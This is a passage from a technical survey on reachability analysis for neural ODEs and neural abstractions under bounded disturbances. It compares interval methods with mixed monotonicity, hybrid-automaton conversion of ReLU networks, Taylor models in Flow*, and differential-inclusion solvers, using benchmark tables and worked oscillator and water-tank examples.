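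## Interval methods and the TNODEV verifier

CORA recomputes a linear approximation and its error bound at every time step. An interval method uses a simpler set, a box, and describes the motion of its sides with a differential equation, so an ordinary numerical solver can compute the whole tube in one run. In June 2026, Sayed and colleagues presented TNODEV, a verifier built around such a method. They define it only for x' = f(x), with no disturbance, but the theory behind it, mixed monotonicity, also covers disturbances.

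### Following the sides of a box

Let a and b be the corners of the box that give its lower and upper bounds. A trajectory can cross the lower bound aᵢ only on the face where xᵢ = aᵢ. If the rate of change of aᵢ never exceeds the lowest rate of change of xᵢ on that face, no trajectory can cross it. Similarly, no trajectory can cross the upper bound bᵢ if the rate of change of bᵢ is never less than the highest rate of change of xᵢ on the face where xᵢ = bᵢ.

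The water tank has one variable, so each side is a single point, and the rule gives a' = N(a) − ε and b' = N(b) + ε. For the hand-built network and an initially empty tank, the interval at time 5 is [1.647, 1.985], which is the exact reachable set of the abstraction. The upper bound reaches 2 at time 5.17, at the same time as the level under the worst disturbance.

With more variables, each side of the box contains infinitely many states. If every xᵢ' increases with all the other variables, then on the side xᵢ = aᵢ, xᵢ' is lowest at the corner a. Few networks have this property. The oscillator doesn't, because y' = −x decreases as x increases, so the lower bound on y depends on the upper bound on x.

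Mixed monotonicity handles both directions. Coogan, in *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, calls a system mixed monotone if it has a decomposition function g(x, x̂) with these properties:

- g(x, x) = N(x) for every state x.
- gᵢ never decreases when a component xⱼ with j ≠ i increases.
- gᵢ never increases when any component of x̂ increases.

The bounds then follow the embedding system

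a' = g(a, b), b' = g(b, a).

This is sound because, for any state x on the lower side in direction i, going from gᵢ(a, b) to gᵢ(x, x) can only raise the first argument and lower the second. Hence gᵢ(a, b) ≤ gᵢ(x, x) = Nᵢ(x), so the lower bound never rises faster than the state. A single trajectory in 2n variables encloses every trajectory of the n-variable network.

A decomposition function always exists, because one can define gᵢ as the exact lowest or highest rate on each side. Coogan warns that this version may have no formula, or that its number of pieces may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

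### Building the function from derivatives

TNODEV uses a simpler decomposition function that requires only bounds on the network's Jacobian. A call takes four steps:

1. Compute a rough tube up to the final time with CORA, and put a box around it.
2. Bound every entry of the Jacobian over this box with interval arithmetic.
3. Add corrections to N that give g the required slopes.
4. Solve the embedding system once.

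For step 3, suppose the derivative of Nᵢ with respect to xⱼ lies between −p and q, where p, q ≥ 0. Adding p(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) to Nᵢ makes the slope in xⱼ nonnegative and the slope in x̂ⱼ equal to −p. Alternatively, one can replace xⱼ with x̂ⱼ in Nᵢ and add q(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ). Coogan suggests choosing the option with the smaller correction, which is zero if the derivative never changes sign.

Large corrections make the box grow faster than necessary, so the first tube should be as narrow as possible. Coogan gives the example x₁' = x₂² + 2, where the derivative with respect to x₂ is 2x₂. If x₂ currently lies between −0.5 and 0.5, x₁ changes at a rate between 2 and 2.25. But if the first tube lets x₂ range from −5 to 5, the lower bound on x₁ changes at a rate of −7.75 and the upper bound at 12.25. With a tube from −0.5 to 0.5, these rates would be 1.25 and 3.25.

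*Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) bounds a network's Jacobian using bounds on the slopes of its activation functions. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) applies the theory to ordinary networks with any Lipschitz activation. To add an activation, the user supplies the function, its derivative, and the points where the derivative is smallest and largest.

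Interval methods therefore also suit ReLU abstractions, which lack the second derivatives that CORA's linearisation needs. They need only first derivatives, which are far fewer than second derivatives. A block with 2,704 state variables has 7.3 million first derivatives. TNODEV loses part of both advantages because it takes its first tube from CORA. Sayed and colleagues include the Jacobian bounds, the corrections and the integration in their list of the computation needed for one call, but they omit this tube.

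### Adding the disturbance

If each component of d(t) is at most ε in size, the embedding system becomes

a' = g(a, b) − ε, b' = g(b, a) + ε,

with ε subtracted from every lower equation and added to every upper one. The soundness argument compares rates at each moment separately, so it does not matter how d changes over time. Coogan proves the result for every piecewise continuous signal, and for disturbances that enter the equations in more complicated ways.

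The first tube must include the disturbance, as it must when bounding the logarithmic norm. For example, with the network N₁ = −20·ReLU(x₂ − 1), N₂ = −x₂ and ε = 1.1, a state that starts at the origin stays there if there is no disturbance. N₁ does not depend on x₂ there, so Jacobian bounds from that tube would lead to no correction, and the embedding system would give −11 as the lower bound on x₁ at time 10. But a constant disturbance of (−1.1, 1.1) pushes x₂ past 1 at time 2.4 and takes x₁ down to −24.2 by time 10.

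Coogan demonstrates the version with disturbances on three vehicles that keep their distance through tanh feedback, which gives the equations the form of a small neural ODE. Each vehicle's acceleration can be disturbed by up to 0.1. One trajectory of the embedding system proves that the vehicles do not collide for 2.25 units of time.

TNODEV could be extended in the same way. It runs on TIRA, a toolbox for interval reachability, and Coogan notes that the original TIRA paper proves essentially the same result for disturbed systems. CORA can already compute the first tube for a disturbed system. As with NNV, the restriction to x' = f(x) comes from how the developers set up the tool, not from the method.

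Some interval tools already accept disturbances. *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) is a Python toolbox for equations x' = f(x, w) with bounds on w. It needs no first tube. At each moment it bounds x' on each side of the current box, for example with interval arithmetic, so the disturbance affects every later bound. A user could enter a neural abstraction directly as f(x, w) = N(x) + w.

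Because immrax runs on graphics processors, it can analyse many pieces of an initial set in parallel. For a vehicle model with four state variables and a neural network controller, analysing 625 pieces took 0.59 seconds on a graphics processor and 27.9 seconds on a CPU. Harapanahalli and colleagues also used immrax to design a controller that swings a pendulum upright even if the torque is off by up to 2% at any moment. In related work, *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) builds an embedding system with disturbance bounds, but takes its bounds on the network from CROWN.

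TNODEV and immrax, like GoTube, use ordinary numerical solvers that do not bound their own error. Harapanahalli and colleagues acknowledge that immrax does not bound rounding errors either.

### What a box costs on an oscillator

For the oscillator that starts at rest, with x' = y and y' = −x + d, the embedding system is

a₁' = a₂, a₂' = −b₁ − ε, b₁' = b₂, b₂' = −a₁ + ε,

where the index 1 stands for x and 2 for y. Let p = b₁ − a₁ be the width of the box in x and q = b₂ − a₂ its width in y. Subtracting the lower equations from the upper ones gives

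p' = q, q' = p + 2ε.

The minus sign that makes the real system turn back disappears because greater uncertainty about x always means greater uncertainty about y'. Starting from zero, the solution p = 2ε(cosh t − 1) grows exponentially, while the true width grows roughly linearly.

The difference is small over short times, and at time 1 the interval for x is 18% too wide. After one period its width is 533ε instead of 8ε, and at time 10π it is 4.4 × 10¹³ ε instead of 40ε. This is the wrapping effect again, because the embedding system effectively puts a new upright box around the set at every moment.

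Strong enough damping can prevent this growth. If we add −cx to the first equation and −cy to the second, the sum of the two widths obeys (p + q)' = (1 − c)(p + q) + 2ε. The box therefore stays bounded only if c is greater than 1, even though the true reachable set stays bounded for any positive c.

Coogan gives a strongly damped example with a much larger disturbance:

x₁' = −x₁ − x₁³ − x₂ − w, x₂' = −x₂ − x₂³ + x₁ + w³, with w between −2 and 2.

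The embedding system has a stable equilibrium, which corresponds to the box from −1.37 to 1.37 in x₁ and from −1.95 to 1.95 in x₂. Every trajectory that starts in this box stays there, and all others approach it. For such systems, an interval method can prove safety over an unlimited time horizon.

Another approach is to choose a network suited to verification from the start. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) trains networks with a mixed-monotone structure and tests the method on functions with known formulas and on models of a pendulum and a tank system.

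### Three ways to run the method

Before TNODEV, *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) compared three variants on undisturbed neural ODEs. The single-step variant solves the embedding system once for the whole time horizon. The incremental variant stops at intermediate times and restarts from the current box. The boundary variant propagates each side of the initial box separately, since the flow map sends the boundary of the box to the boundary of its image.

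The table gives each variant's tightness score and computation time on a two-variable spiral and a five-variable system called the fixed-point attractor (FPA). Lower scores are better, and the FPA scores are for that system's first two variables.

| Variant | Spiral, score | Spiral, time | FPA, score | FPA, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 24.59 | 0.66 s | 2.29 | 0.83 s |
| Incremental | 24.59 | 63.13 s | 2.29 | 25.41 s |
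| Boundary | 12.05 | 2.84 s | 2.29 | 7.06 s |

The incremental variant took up to 96 times as long and did not improve the results. The embedding system is an ordinary differential equation, so stopping and restarting it from the same state does not change its solution. Restarting could help only if the tool also recomputed the Jacobian bounds for each shorter interval and found tighter ones.

The boundary variant halved the score on the spiral, where each side of the initial box has zero width in one direction. It made no difference on the FPA system, probably because the first two variables do not influence the other three or each other. The sides where x₁ is smallest and largest contain the full range of every other variable, so their boxes together have the same bounds as the box for the whole set.

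Sayed and colleagues also tried sampled-data mixed monotonicity, which bounds the derivatives of the flow map instead of those of the network. The single-step version scored 12.14 on the spiral, about half the standard method's score, but 33.57 on the FPA system. The method is also less suitable for abstraction error. Coogan's version with a disturbance assumes that the disturbance is constant over each sampling period, so the computed box can miss states that a varying disturbance would reach.

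### How TNODEV searches and splits

A single box is often too wide to prove a property, so TNODEV splits the initial set and repeats the analysis. The property is normally a condition on the final state, such as lying in a given safe box.

TNODEV first looks for a counterexample by simulating trajectories from the corners of the initial set, its centre and some random points. If a trajectory violates the property, TNODEV stops with the verdict FALSIFIED and returns that trajectory. If the neural ODE is an abstraction of another system, an engineer could simulate that system's original equations instead, so that any counterexample is genuine.

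If the search finds nothing, TNODEV computes a final box for the whole initial set. If this box satisfies the property, the verdict is SAFE. Otherwise TNODEV cuts the initial set in half along one variable, analyses both halves, and keeps splitting every piece that fails. Several processor cores can work on different pieces at once. When all pieces pass, the verdict is SAFE. If TNODEV reaches its limit on iterations or time first, the verdict is UNKNOWN.

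Sayed and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the variable to split:

- The naive rule chooses the variable with the widest range.
- The sensitivity rule (MSIR) multiplies half of each variable's range by the largest possible size of any derivative with respect to that variable, and chooses the largest product.
- The gradient rule (ING) moves the piece slightly along each variable, recomputes the final box, and chooses the variable for which its width changes most. This takes n extra reachability computations per split.

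The rules were tested on six problems, with limits of 5,000 iterations and two hours. The table gives the number of iterations and the total time.

| Problem | State variables | Naive | Sensitivity | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, linear | 2 | 31 (6.8 s) | 29 (6.5 s) | UNKNOWN after 5,000 (13 min) |
| Spiral, nonlinear | 2 | 5 (15.6 s) | 3 (10.8 s) | 11 (47.0 s) |
| FPA | 5 | 17 (53.8 s) | 9 (34.5 s) | 3 (53.8 s) |
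| CartPole | 12 | 2,037 (2.7 min) | 63 (56 s) | UNKNOWN after 5,000 (54 min) |
| Cruise control, linear | 8 | 15 (4.8 min) | 7 (2.7 min) | UNKNOWN after 1,087 (2 h) |
| Cruise control, nonlinear | 8 | 41 (20.0 min) | 37 (29.6 min) | UNKNOWN after 607 (2 h) |

Fourteen of the 18 runs ended with SAFE, and all four UNKNOWN verdicts came from runs using the gradient rule. Sayed and colleagues recommend the sensitivity rule as the default, although it was slower than the naive rule on the nonlinear cruise control problem.

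CartPole shows the benefit of the sensitivity rule most clearly. The initial set has the same width in all 12 variables, so the naive rule initially gives no basis for choosing which to split. It ended with 1,019 pieces, almost as many as halving ten variables once would produce, while the sensitivity rule needed only 32. But the problem is easier than its 12 variables suggest, because each variable initially ranges over only 0.0002, which is small compared with safe ranges such as the 0.03 allowed for the cart's position.

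Sayed and colleagues attribute the gradient rule's failures to its extra computations and to poor choices based on local estimates. The failure on the linear spiral has a more specific explanation. In a linear system, the width of the final box depends on the size of the initial piece but not on its position. Moving the piece therefore doesn't change the width, so the rule has to choose between estimates that are all zero apart from numerical error.

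Mixed monotonicity also failed on large linear blocks. For MNIST classifiers with blocks of 676 and 1,690 state variables, it proved no image robust when every pixel could vary. With only one uncertain pixel, it succeeded on individual images but took about 26 minutes per image. Sayed and colleagues attribute the failure to wrapping. For these blocks, they instead use the exact matrix exponential and enclose only the final result in a box.

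### Why splitting cannot remove the disturbance

Splitting makes the initial pieces smaller, but ε stays the same for every piece. Suppose the oscillator starts in a square of side 0.1 with ε = 0.01. After half a period, the width of the computed box in x is

0.1·e^π + 0.02·(cosh π − 1) = 2.31 + 0.21.

The first term comes from the initial set and the second from the disturbance. Dividing each side of the square into 10 parts gives 100 pieces and reduces the first term to 0.23. With 10,000 pieces it falls to 0.02. The second term remains 0.21 because even a single initial state produces a box of that width.

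The true spread from a single starting state is 0.04, or 0.02 in each direction. Suppose the undisturbed trajectories stay 0.05 inside the safe range of x. The disturbed system is then safe, but each piece's box extends at least 0.106 to either side of its undisturbed trajectory, so the boxes for pieces near the edge always reach outside the safe range. A version of TNODEV with a disturbance would keep splitting until it reached its limit, then return UNKNOWN.

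In a nonlinear network, smaller pieces can also narrow the first tube, which tightens the Jacobian bounds and may reduce the width due to the disturbance. That width still cannot fall below the true spread the disturbance causes from a single state.

TNODEV splits only the initial set. Splitting the box again at intermediate times would help more, because it would stop the accumulated width from growing exponentially, but each round of splitting multiplies the number of pieces.

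A change of coordinates can be more effective. In coordinates that rotate with the undisturbed oscillator, only the disturbance moves the state. An interval method then gives the exact width in x after one period, 8ε. No single rotation follows all trajectories of a nonlinear network, so a tool would have to keep adapting the coordinates and bound the remaining nonlinear motion.

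## Hybrid automata and Taylor models with a bounded disturbance

GoTube, NNV's neural ODE layer and TNODEV all start from x' = N(x) and would need changes to handle d(t). Abate and colleagues instead kept the disturbance and rewrote the network as a kind of model that older solvers already accept. A ReLU network becomes a hybrid automaton, with a separate linear equation in each region of the state space. Edwards and colleagues later added sigmoid networks, whose output can be written as a formula and passed to Flow\*, which could already handle such disturbances. CPS-VO's *FLOW\** (2017), an entry in a library of verification tools, lists Flow\* under systems with "bounded time-varying uncertainties".

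### From on/off patterns to regions

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. If we fix which units are on, each unit outputs either its input or 0, so the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. For a network with one hidden layer, N(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, this function is A x + b with

A = W₂DW₁, b = W₂Db₁ + b₂,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Each further layer adds another diagonal matrix and another weight matrix to the product.

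The pattern applies wherever the inputs of the "on" units are at least 0 and those of the "off" units at most 0. These conditions are linear inequalities in x, so the region is a polyhedron. In the hybrid automaton, each region is a mode with the equation

x' = Ax + b + d, ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

and the state may stay in the mode only while it lies in the polyhedron. The conversion adds no error, because the automaton has the same trajectories as the disturbed network.

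The automaton also needs transitions between modes, but only where trajectories cross a face that two regions share. Checking the direction of motion at every face takes time, so Abate and colleagues allow a transition between any two regions that share at least a corner. The extra transitions are harmless because the state can take one only if it already lies in the region it is switching to.

The automaton has no equation outside X, so a safety proof must also show that the computed set stays inside.

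### Finding the patterns that occur

A network with H hidden units has 2^H on/off patterns, but for most of them, no state satisfies all the inequalities that the pattern imposes. Each pattern can be tested by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. One of the networks in the 2022 experiments has two layers of 14 units and therefore about 268 million patterns, of which only 12 occur.

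Abate and colleagues find these patterns with a tree search. The search starts with all of X and the first unit, and solves two linear programs to check whether the unit can be on somewhere in X and whether it can be off. If both are possible, the search splits X in two and searches each part separately. Otherwise it fixes the unit's state and moves to the next unit. Units in later layers also cut the remaining polyhedron along a flat boundary, because their inputs are affine in x once the earlier units are fixed.

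Every surviving branch contains at least one region, so a network with H units and M regions needs at most 2HM linear programs. The network with 28 units and 12 regions needs at most 672.

The number of regions still limits the method. For the three-variable steam governor, doubling a single layer from 10 to 20 units raised the average number of regions from 27 to 236. Abate and colleagues note that tools for hybrid automata are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred modes. However, trained networks have far fewer regions than they could. A layer of 16 units can divide a six-dimensional space into up to 14,893 regions, but the networks Edwards and colleagues trained for the six-variable water tank had between 11 and 25.

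### The water tank as a two-region automaton

In the hand-built tank network, the only change of pattern between levels 0 and 2 is at 0.5. The automaton therefore has two modes:

x' = 1.4116 − 1.4142x + d for 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5,

x' = 0.9402 − 0.4714x + d for 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 2,

with |d| ≤ 0.0884 in both. In the benchmark of Abate and colleagues, the initial level is between 0 and 0.01, and the task is to prove that it stays below 2 for 2 units of time.

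The highest trajectory starts at 0.01 and has d = 0.0884 throughout. In the first region it follows x(t) = 1.0607 − 1.0507e^(−1.4142t) and reaches 0.5 at time 0.444. The lowest trajectory starts at 0 with d = −0.0884, follows x(t) = 0.9357(1 − e^(−1.4142t)), and reaches 0.5 at time 0.541. Between these two times, the reachable set lies partly in each region. The real tank passes 0.5 between times 0.491 and 0.498, depending on its initial level.

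The second equation then applies. The table gives the exact reachable sets of the automaton and of the real tank. The middle column uses the smaller error range for levels above 0.5, where f(x) − N(x) lies between 0.0295 and 0.0884.

| Time | One error bound for both regions | Separate error bounds | Real tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.755 to 0.888 | 0.803 to 0.888 | 0.840 to 0.844 |
| 2 | 1.150 to 1.374 | 1.275 to 1.374 | 1.299 to 1.302 |

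The upper bound rises with time and reaches only 1.374 at time 2, so the tank is safe. Almost all of the width comes from the disturbance, because the real tank's levels differ by less than 0.005. Separate bounds remove more than a third of the width at time 1 and more than half at time 2.

With more variables, the exact set has no such simple description. SpaceEx, the solver Abate and colleagues chose, is specialised for linear equations and describes a convex set by how far it extends in a list of directions. To find how far the set extends in direction v after a step of length h, it takes how far the current set extends in direction e^(hAᵀ)v and adds the farthest the disturbance can push the state in direction v during the step. The result covers any signal d(t), including one that changes at every moment.

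The boundaries between regions are harder to handle. If SpaceEx used steps of 0.01 for the tank, about ten successive sets would overlap the level 0.5, each a possible starting set for the second mode. If each of these led to ten more at another boundary, there would be a hundred. SpaceEx therefore merges neighbouring sets into larger convex ones, which adds some states that the system cannot reach.

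### The 2022 comparison with Flow\*

Abate and colleagues compared their method with Flow\* applied to the original equations. The task was to prove that a system avoids a given set of bad states.

| Model | Variables | Regions | Flow\* | Neural abstraction, total | SpaceEx alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 8 | 1.3 s | 215 s | 1.8 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 29 | 62 s | 219 s | 0.5 s |
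| Exponential | 2 | 12 | blew up (1,034 s) | 308 s | 3.3 s |
| Water tank | 1 | 6 | could not analyse | 49 s | 0.05 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 12 | could not analyse | 19 s | 5.5 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 32 | could not analyse | 59 s | 5.1 s |

For the jet engine, the neural abstraction took 165 times as long as Flow\*, which handles the engine's cubic polynomial equations very well. The exponential model is much harder for Flow\* because it contains the term sin(exp(y³ + 1)). Even with polynomials of degree 30, Flow\*'s error bounds grew out of control before the end of the one-second horizon.

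SpaceEx itself needed at most 5.5 seconds. Training and certification took most of the remaining time, but an engineer has to do them only once per system, since ε holds everywhere in X. For the steam governor, the engineer could reuse the abstraction to check many initial sets or many sets of bad states at perhaps half a second per check, while Flow\* might need about a minute each time. Reuse works only if the abstraction is accurate enough for every check. The experiment tested one pair of initial and bad states per model, and Abate and colleagues did not compare how tight the two tools' sets were, because the tools represent them differently.

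### Why infinite slopes stop being a problem

Flow\* builds its polynomials from the derivatives of the right-hand side, so it cannot start from the tank's initial set, which includes the level 0. Ariadne, another solver for nonlinear systems, does not explicitly require a Lipschitz constant, but Abate and colleagues report that it also fails on roots at zero because of numerical instability.

After the conversion, the solver receives only linear equations, and the steep part of √x has become part of the disturbance. Certifying ε requires comparing the values of f and N, which stay close near 0 even though their slopes do not.

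The first of the two models called non-Lipschitz has the equations x' = y and y' = √x, and its initial set includes the origin. A trajectory from the origin can stay there forever, or it can follow x = t⁴/144, y = t³/36. The system therefore has no flow map even without a disturbance, so a method such as GoTube cannot be applied to it. The neural abstraction covers both trajectories because its soundness proof applies to every solution of the original equations. In the abstraction, the two trajectories correspond to different disturbance signals d(t).

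### One Taylor-model step for a sigmoid network

A sigmoid network is smooth, so it has no regions to enumerate. Edwards and colleagues write its output as a formula and give x' = N(x) + d to Flow\*. Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám, in *Flow\* 1.2*, describe the basic loop, to which the disturbance adds one term. A step of length h works as follows:

1. Expand the undisturbed solution as a polynomial p(z, t) in the initial state and time.
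2. Guess an interval I for the distance between the true solution and p.
3. Insert every function that stays within I of p into the integral form of the equation, x₀ + ∫(N(x(s)) + [−ε, ε]) ds. If the result also stays within I of p, the guess is correct for every disturbance signal. If not, enlarge I or shorten the step.
4. Use p(z, h) and the confirmed interval as the starting set for the next step.

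Take again the one-neuron network N(x) = −tanh(x), where tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, with states between 0.4 and 0.6, ε = 0.05 and a step of 0.1. If z is the initial distance from 0.5, the polynomial of degree two is

p(z, t) = 0.5 + z − 0.4621t − 0.7864zt + 0.1817t².

Suppose Flow\* tries the interval [−0.01, 0.01]. The rate at which the solution drifts from p has three parts. The error of the polynomial contributes between −0.002 and 0.006. The interval contributes at most 0.0089 in either direction, because N changes by at most 0.89 per unit on these states. The disturbance contributes up to 0.05 in either direction. Over 0.1 units of time, the total drift lies between −0.0061 and 0.0065, which is inside [−0.01, 0.01], so the interval is valid. The set at the end of the step is [0.357, 0.554], and the exact reachable set is [0.359, 0.553].

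With a disturbance bounded by ε, the verified remainder interval must extend at least about εh in both directions for a step of length h. Without the disturbance, the interval could be less than a tenth as wide. Raising the degree of the polynomial, the usual way to make a Taylor model more precise, does little here because it reduces only the truncation error.

The disturbance also affects which settings work. In a 2020 competition, Flow\* analysed an undisturbed enzyme model with steps of 0.1 and a guess of [−0.001, 0.001] (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2020, *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*). A disturbance of 0.08, a typical error for the sigmoid networks below, would alone contribute 0.008 per step, so the guess would fail unless the user widened it or cut the step to less than 0.0125.

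The confirmed intervals then accumulate from step to step. Flow\* can postpone the wrapping effect by tracking them symbolically, which it does for 300 steps at a time in the enzyme experiment. Its results also account for rounding errors.

### Constant, affine and sigmoid networks compared

Edwards and colleagues also tried a simpler network whose last hidden layer uses step functions that output 0 or 1. The rate of change is then constant in each region, apart from the disturbance. PHAVer, a solver for such automata, does not need matrix exponentials. Within one region, a time-varying disturbance cannot move the state further than a constant one can, because only its average affects the displacement when the rate does not depend on the state.

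These networks are harder to train because a step function has zero slope almost everywhere, which leaves gradient descent with no information to use. Edwards and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of candidate networks towards the best ones found so far. This method can minimise the largest error over the samples directly, but it converges more slowly than gradient descent and works less well on large networks.

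Constant pieces also approximate less well than linear ones. On the water tank, the rate of change falls from 1.5 to 0.086 between levels 0 and 2, so a constant approximation needs at least eight pieces to match the error of 0.0884 that the hand-built network achieves with two linear pieces.

Edwards and colleagues ran each combination ten times and computed the reach tube over one second. The table gives averages, and its error bounds are sums over all coordinates. The last column covers only the reachability solver.

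| Model | Network | Error bound | Regions | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | constant | 0.22 | 5.3 | 0.01 s |
| | affine (ReLU) | 0.09 | 7.0 | 0.08 s |
| | sigmoid | 0.07 | 1 | 4.4 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | constant | 1.21 | 26.5 | 0.74 s |
| | affine (ReLU) | 0.12 | 14.0 | 0.99 s |
| | sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 69 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | constant | 1.97 | 73.4 | 16 s |
| | affine (ReLU) | 0.12 | 23.8 | 4.4 s |
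| | sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 266 s |
| Water tank, 4 variables | constant | 2.57 | 1.5 | 16 s |
| | affine (ReLU) | 0.80 | 8.1 | 0.13 s |
| | sigmoid | 0.35 | 1 | 30 s |

ReLU networks look like the best compromise between error and solver time. On the first three models, sigmoid networks lowered the error bound by 22% to 33%, but the solver took 55 to 70 times as long. On the four-variable tank, sigmoid networks more than halved the error. They also need fewer neurons, for example 4 instead of 12 on the one-variable tank.

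The constant networks were fastest only on the two easiest models. On the second non-Lipschitz model, they had three times as many regions as the ReLU networks and 16 times the error. With an error of 1.97, the disturbance can change each coordinate by about 1 within the one-second horizon, in a domain that only extends from −1 to 1. In a further test, certifying a separate bound for each region reduced the average error from 1.89 to 1.20 and PHAVer's time from 16.5 to 7.9 seconds, but an error of 1.20 is still very coarse. Training evidently failed on the four-variable tank, where most of the networks must have had only one region and so approximated the whole system by a single constant rate.

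The times do not show which method proves a given property fastest, because the tubes differ in width and Edwards and colleagues checked no safety property, arguing that any choice of bad states would be arbitrary. The averages exclude three tube computations that failed, two for sigmoid networks on the second non-Lipschitz model and one for a constant network on the four-variable tank.

### Solvers for differential inclusions

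Flow\* puts the disturbance into an error interval, which discards all information about how the disturbance acted. Ariadne keeps some of this information. *Higher Order Method for Differential Inclusions* (Živanović Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2020) replaces the arbitrary disturbance in each time step with a simple function that has a few unknown parameters, then adds a proven bound on the error this introduces. The parameters become extra variables of a Taylor model.

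The oscillator that starts at rest, with a force of size at most ε, illustrates the benefit. Suppose the tool uses steps of 0.1 up to time 10π, when the true reachable set is a disc of radius 20ε. The simplest choice, replacing the force with zero, adds an error of up to 0.1ε per step and gives a total bound of 31.4ε, the same as the logarithmic-norm bound.

A better choice is to replace the force in each step with its average over that step. The two trajectories then receive the same total push and differ only because of its timing, so the error per step is at most about 0.0025ε. Over 314 steps this adds up to 0.8ε, and the bound is 20.8ε. Using a constant that may change at every step is therefore sound if the tool adds the timing error, whereas using a single constant for the whole run is not.

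If the tool uses a linear function of time in each step, it can also match the timing of the push, and the error per step then shrinks with the cube of the step length. The linear function may have to exceed the original limits. For example, to approximate a force that switches from −ε to ε halfway through a step, it has to run from −1.5ε to 1.5ε.

The main drawback is the number of parameters, since each step adds as many as n + 2m for n state variables and m disturbances. Abstraction error acts on every state variable, so m = n, and a two-variable system can accumulate 1,500 parameters in 250 steps. Ariadne therefore regularly moves the least influential parameters into the error interval. On the Rössler attractor, a chaotic system, it took less than a minute with this simplification but produced no result within eight hours without it.

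Živanović Gonzalez and colleagues compared Ariadne with Flow\* and CORA on ten systems with time-varying disturbances. On a version of the jet engine with disturbances of up to 0.005, the average width of the final set was 0.065 for Ariadne, 0.072 for Flow\* and 0.085 for CORA. Ariadne took 28 seconds, Flow\* 7.4 and CORA 3.7. The widths differed much more on a predator-prey model, where Ariadne's was 0.069, CORA's was 0.60, and Flow\* failed. With four times the disturbance, Flow\* and CORA both failed, and Ariadne took 5,032 seconds to compute a set 0.86 wide. On weakly nonlinear systems, Flow\* and CORA did as well as Ariadne or better.

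A neural abstraction of the jet engine would have a larger disturbance than this. The smallest bound that Abate and colleagues certified was 0.04, and even the much larger networks of Mathiesen and colleagues only reached 0.012. These are also ReLU networks, while Ariadne's error formulas and the Lohner-type method of Kapela and Zgliczynski both need a differentiable right-hand side. An interval method in *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (2020) uses Lipschitz bounds instead of exact derivatives, so it might work for a ReLU network without a division into regions, though such bounds tend to give wider sets.

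### Recent versions and uses on neural networks

Not every current solver accepts a time-varying disturbance. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) includes a competition problem about a car with disturbed steering and acceleration. JuliaReach still replaced the disturbances with unknown constants and took 32 seconds, while CORA let them vary over time and took 152 seconds. DynIbex, which encloses the steps of Runge–Kutta methods, a standard family of numerical schemes, proved the car safe in 573 seconds.

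Ariadne could not enter this test because it supports disturbances only in systems without mode switches. For the same reason, it cannot handle ReLU abstractions in the form of hybrid automata, which combine switches with disturbances. Its developers plan to support this combination, and had the same plan in 2024. SpaceEx can handle both, but it has no recent results in this competition. Only CORA and JuliaReach entered the category for linear dynamics, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026).

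Since 2023, work combining these solvers with neural networks seems to have focused on networks that control a physical system. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 such problems. One of them, CROWN-Reach, bounds the controller's output with linear functions and passes these to Flow\*, which computes the motion of the physical system. Flow\* therefore never has to expand the network itself as a polynomial. In most of these problems, the controller updates its output only at fixed intervals, between 0.1 and 1 second in several cases, and the equations between updates are short formulas. In a neural ODE, the network determines the rate of change at every moment, so the solver has to enclose the network's output throughout each step.

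One of the 12 problems, a model of a car, includes an acceleration error of at most 0.0001. The smallest bound that Mathiesen and colleagues certified in their comparison with dReal was 70 times larger.

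## Why large learned networks make reachable sets hard to compute

A solver that accepts x' = N(x) + d may still run for hours or fail if N is a large network. Trained networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have more neurons and layers than they need to represent the vector field, the function that gives the rate of change at each state. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* that engineers train them anyway because a large network is often easier to train to a given accuracy than a small one. If the network is large enough, engineers can later remove up to half of its parameters and still recover the original performance.

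Adding neurons slows a simulation roughly in proportion to their number. It can slow reachability analysis far more because it also loosens the bounds, which forces the tool to take smaller steps, use higher-degree polynomials or split the set.

### State variables, neurons and nonlinearity

The number of state variables determines how much a tool has to store. A polynomial of degree 8 has 45 coefficients in 2 variables and 125,970 in 12, however many neurons the network has. The number of neurons determines how much computation these coefficients require and how large the error interval becomes.

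A tool can limit the extra computation that more state variables require by storing less. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* presents DiffReach, which keeps only the linear terms of each polynomial and a few products with time, so its storage grows with the square of the number of variables. On a graphics processor, it took 0.14 seconds for a drone with 12 state variables and 0.20 seconds for six coupled drones with 72 in total. These tests appear to use physical formulas for the drones' motion, so they provide little evidence of how much computation a large network would require.

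The random networks that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analysed with NNV do not separate the effects of state variables and neurons on computing time either, because the networks with more state variables also had more neurons. The larger block had 2 hidden neurons for two state variables and 10 for five. Their spiral models allow a cleaner comparison of linear and tanh neurons, because both models have two state variables and ten hidden neurons. Flow\* took 4 seconds on the linear model but did not finish within two hours on the tanh model, while NNV's time rose from about 8 to 47 seconds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried only three to five settings per tool, so an expert might get Flow\* to finish.

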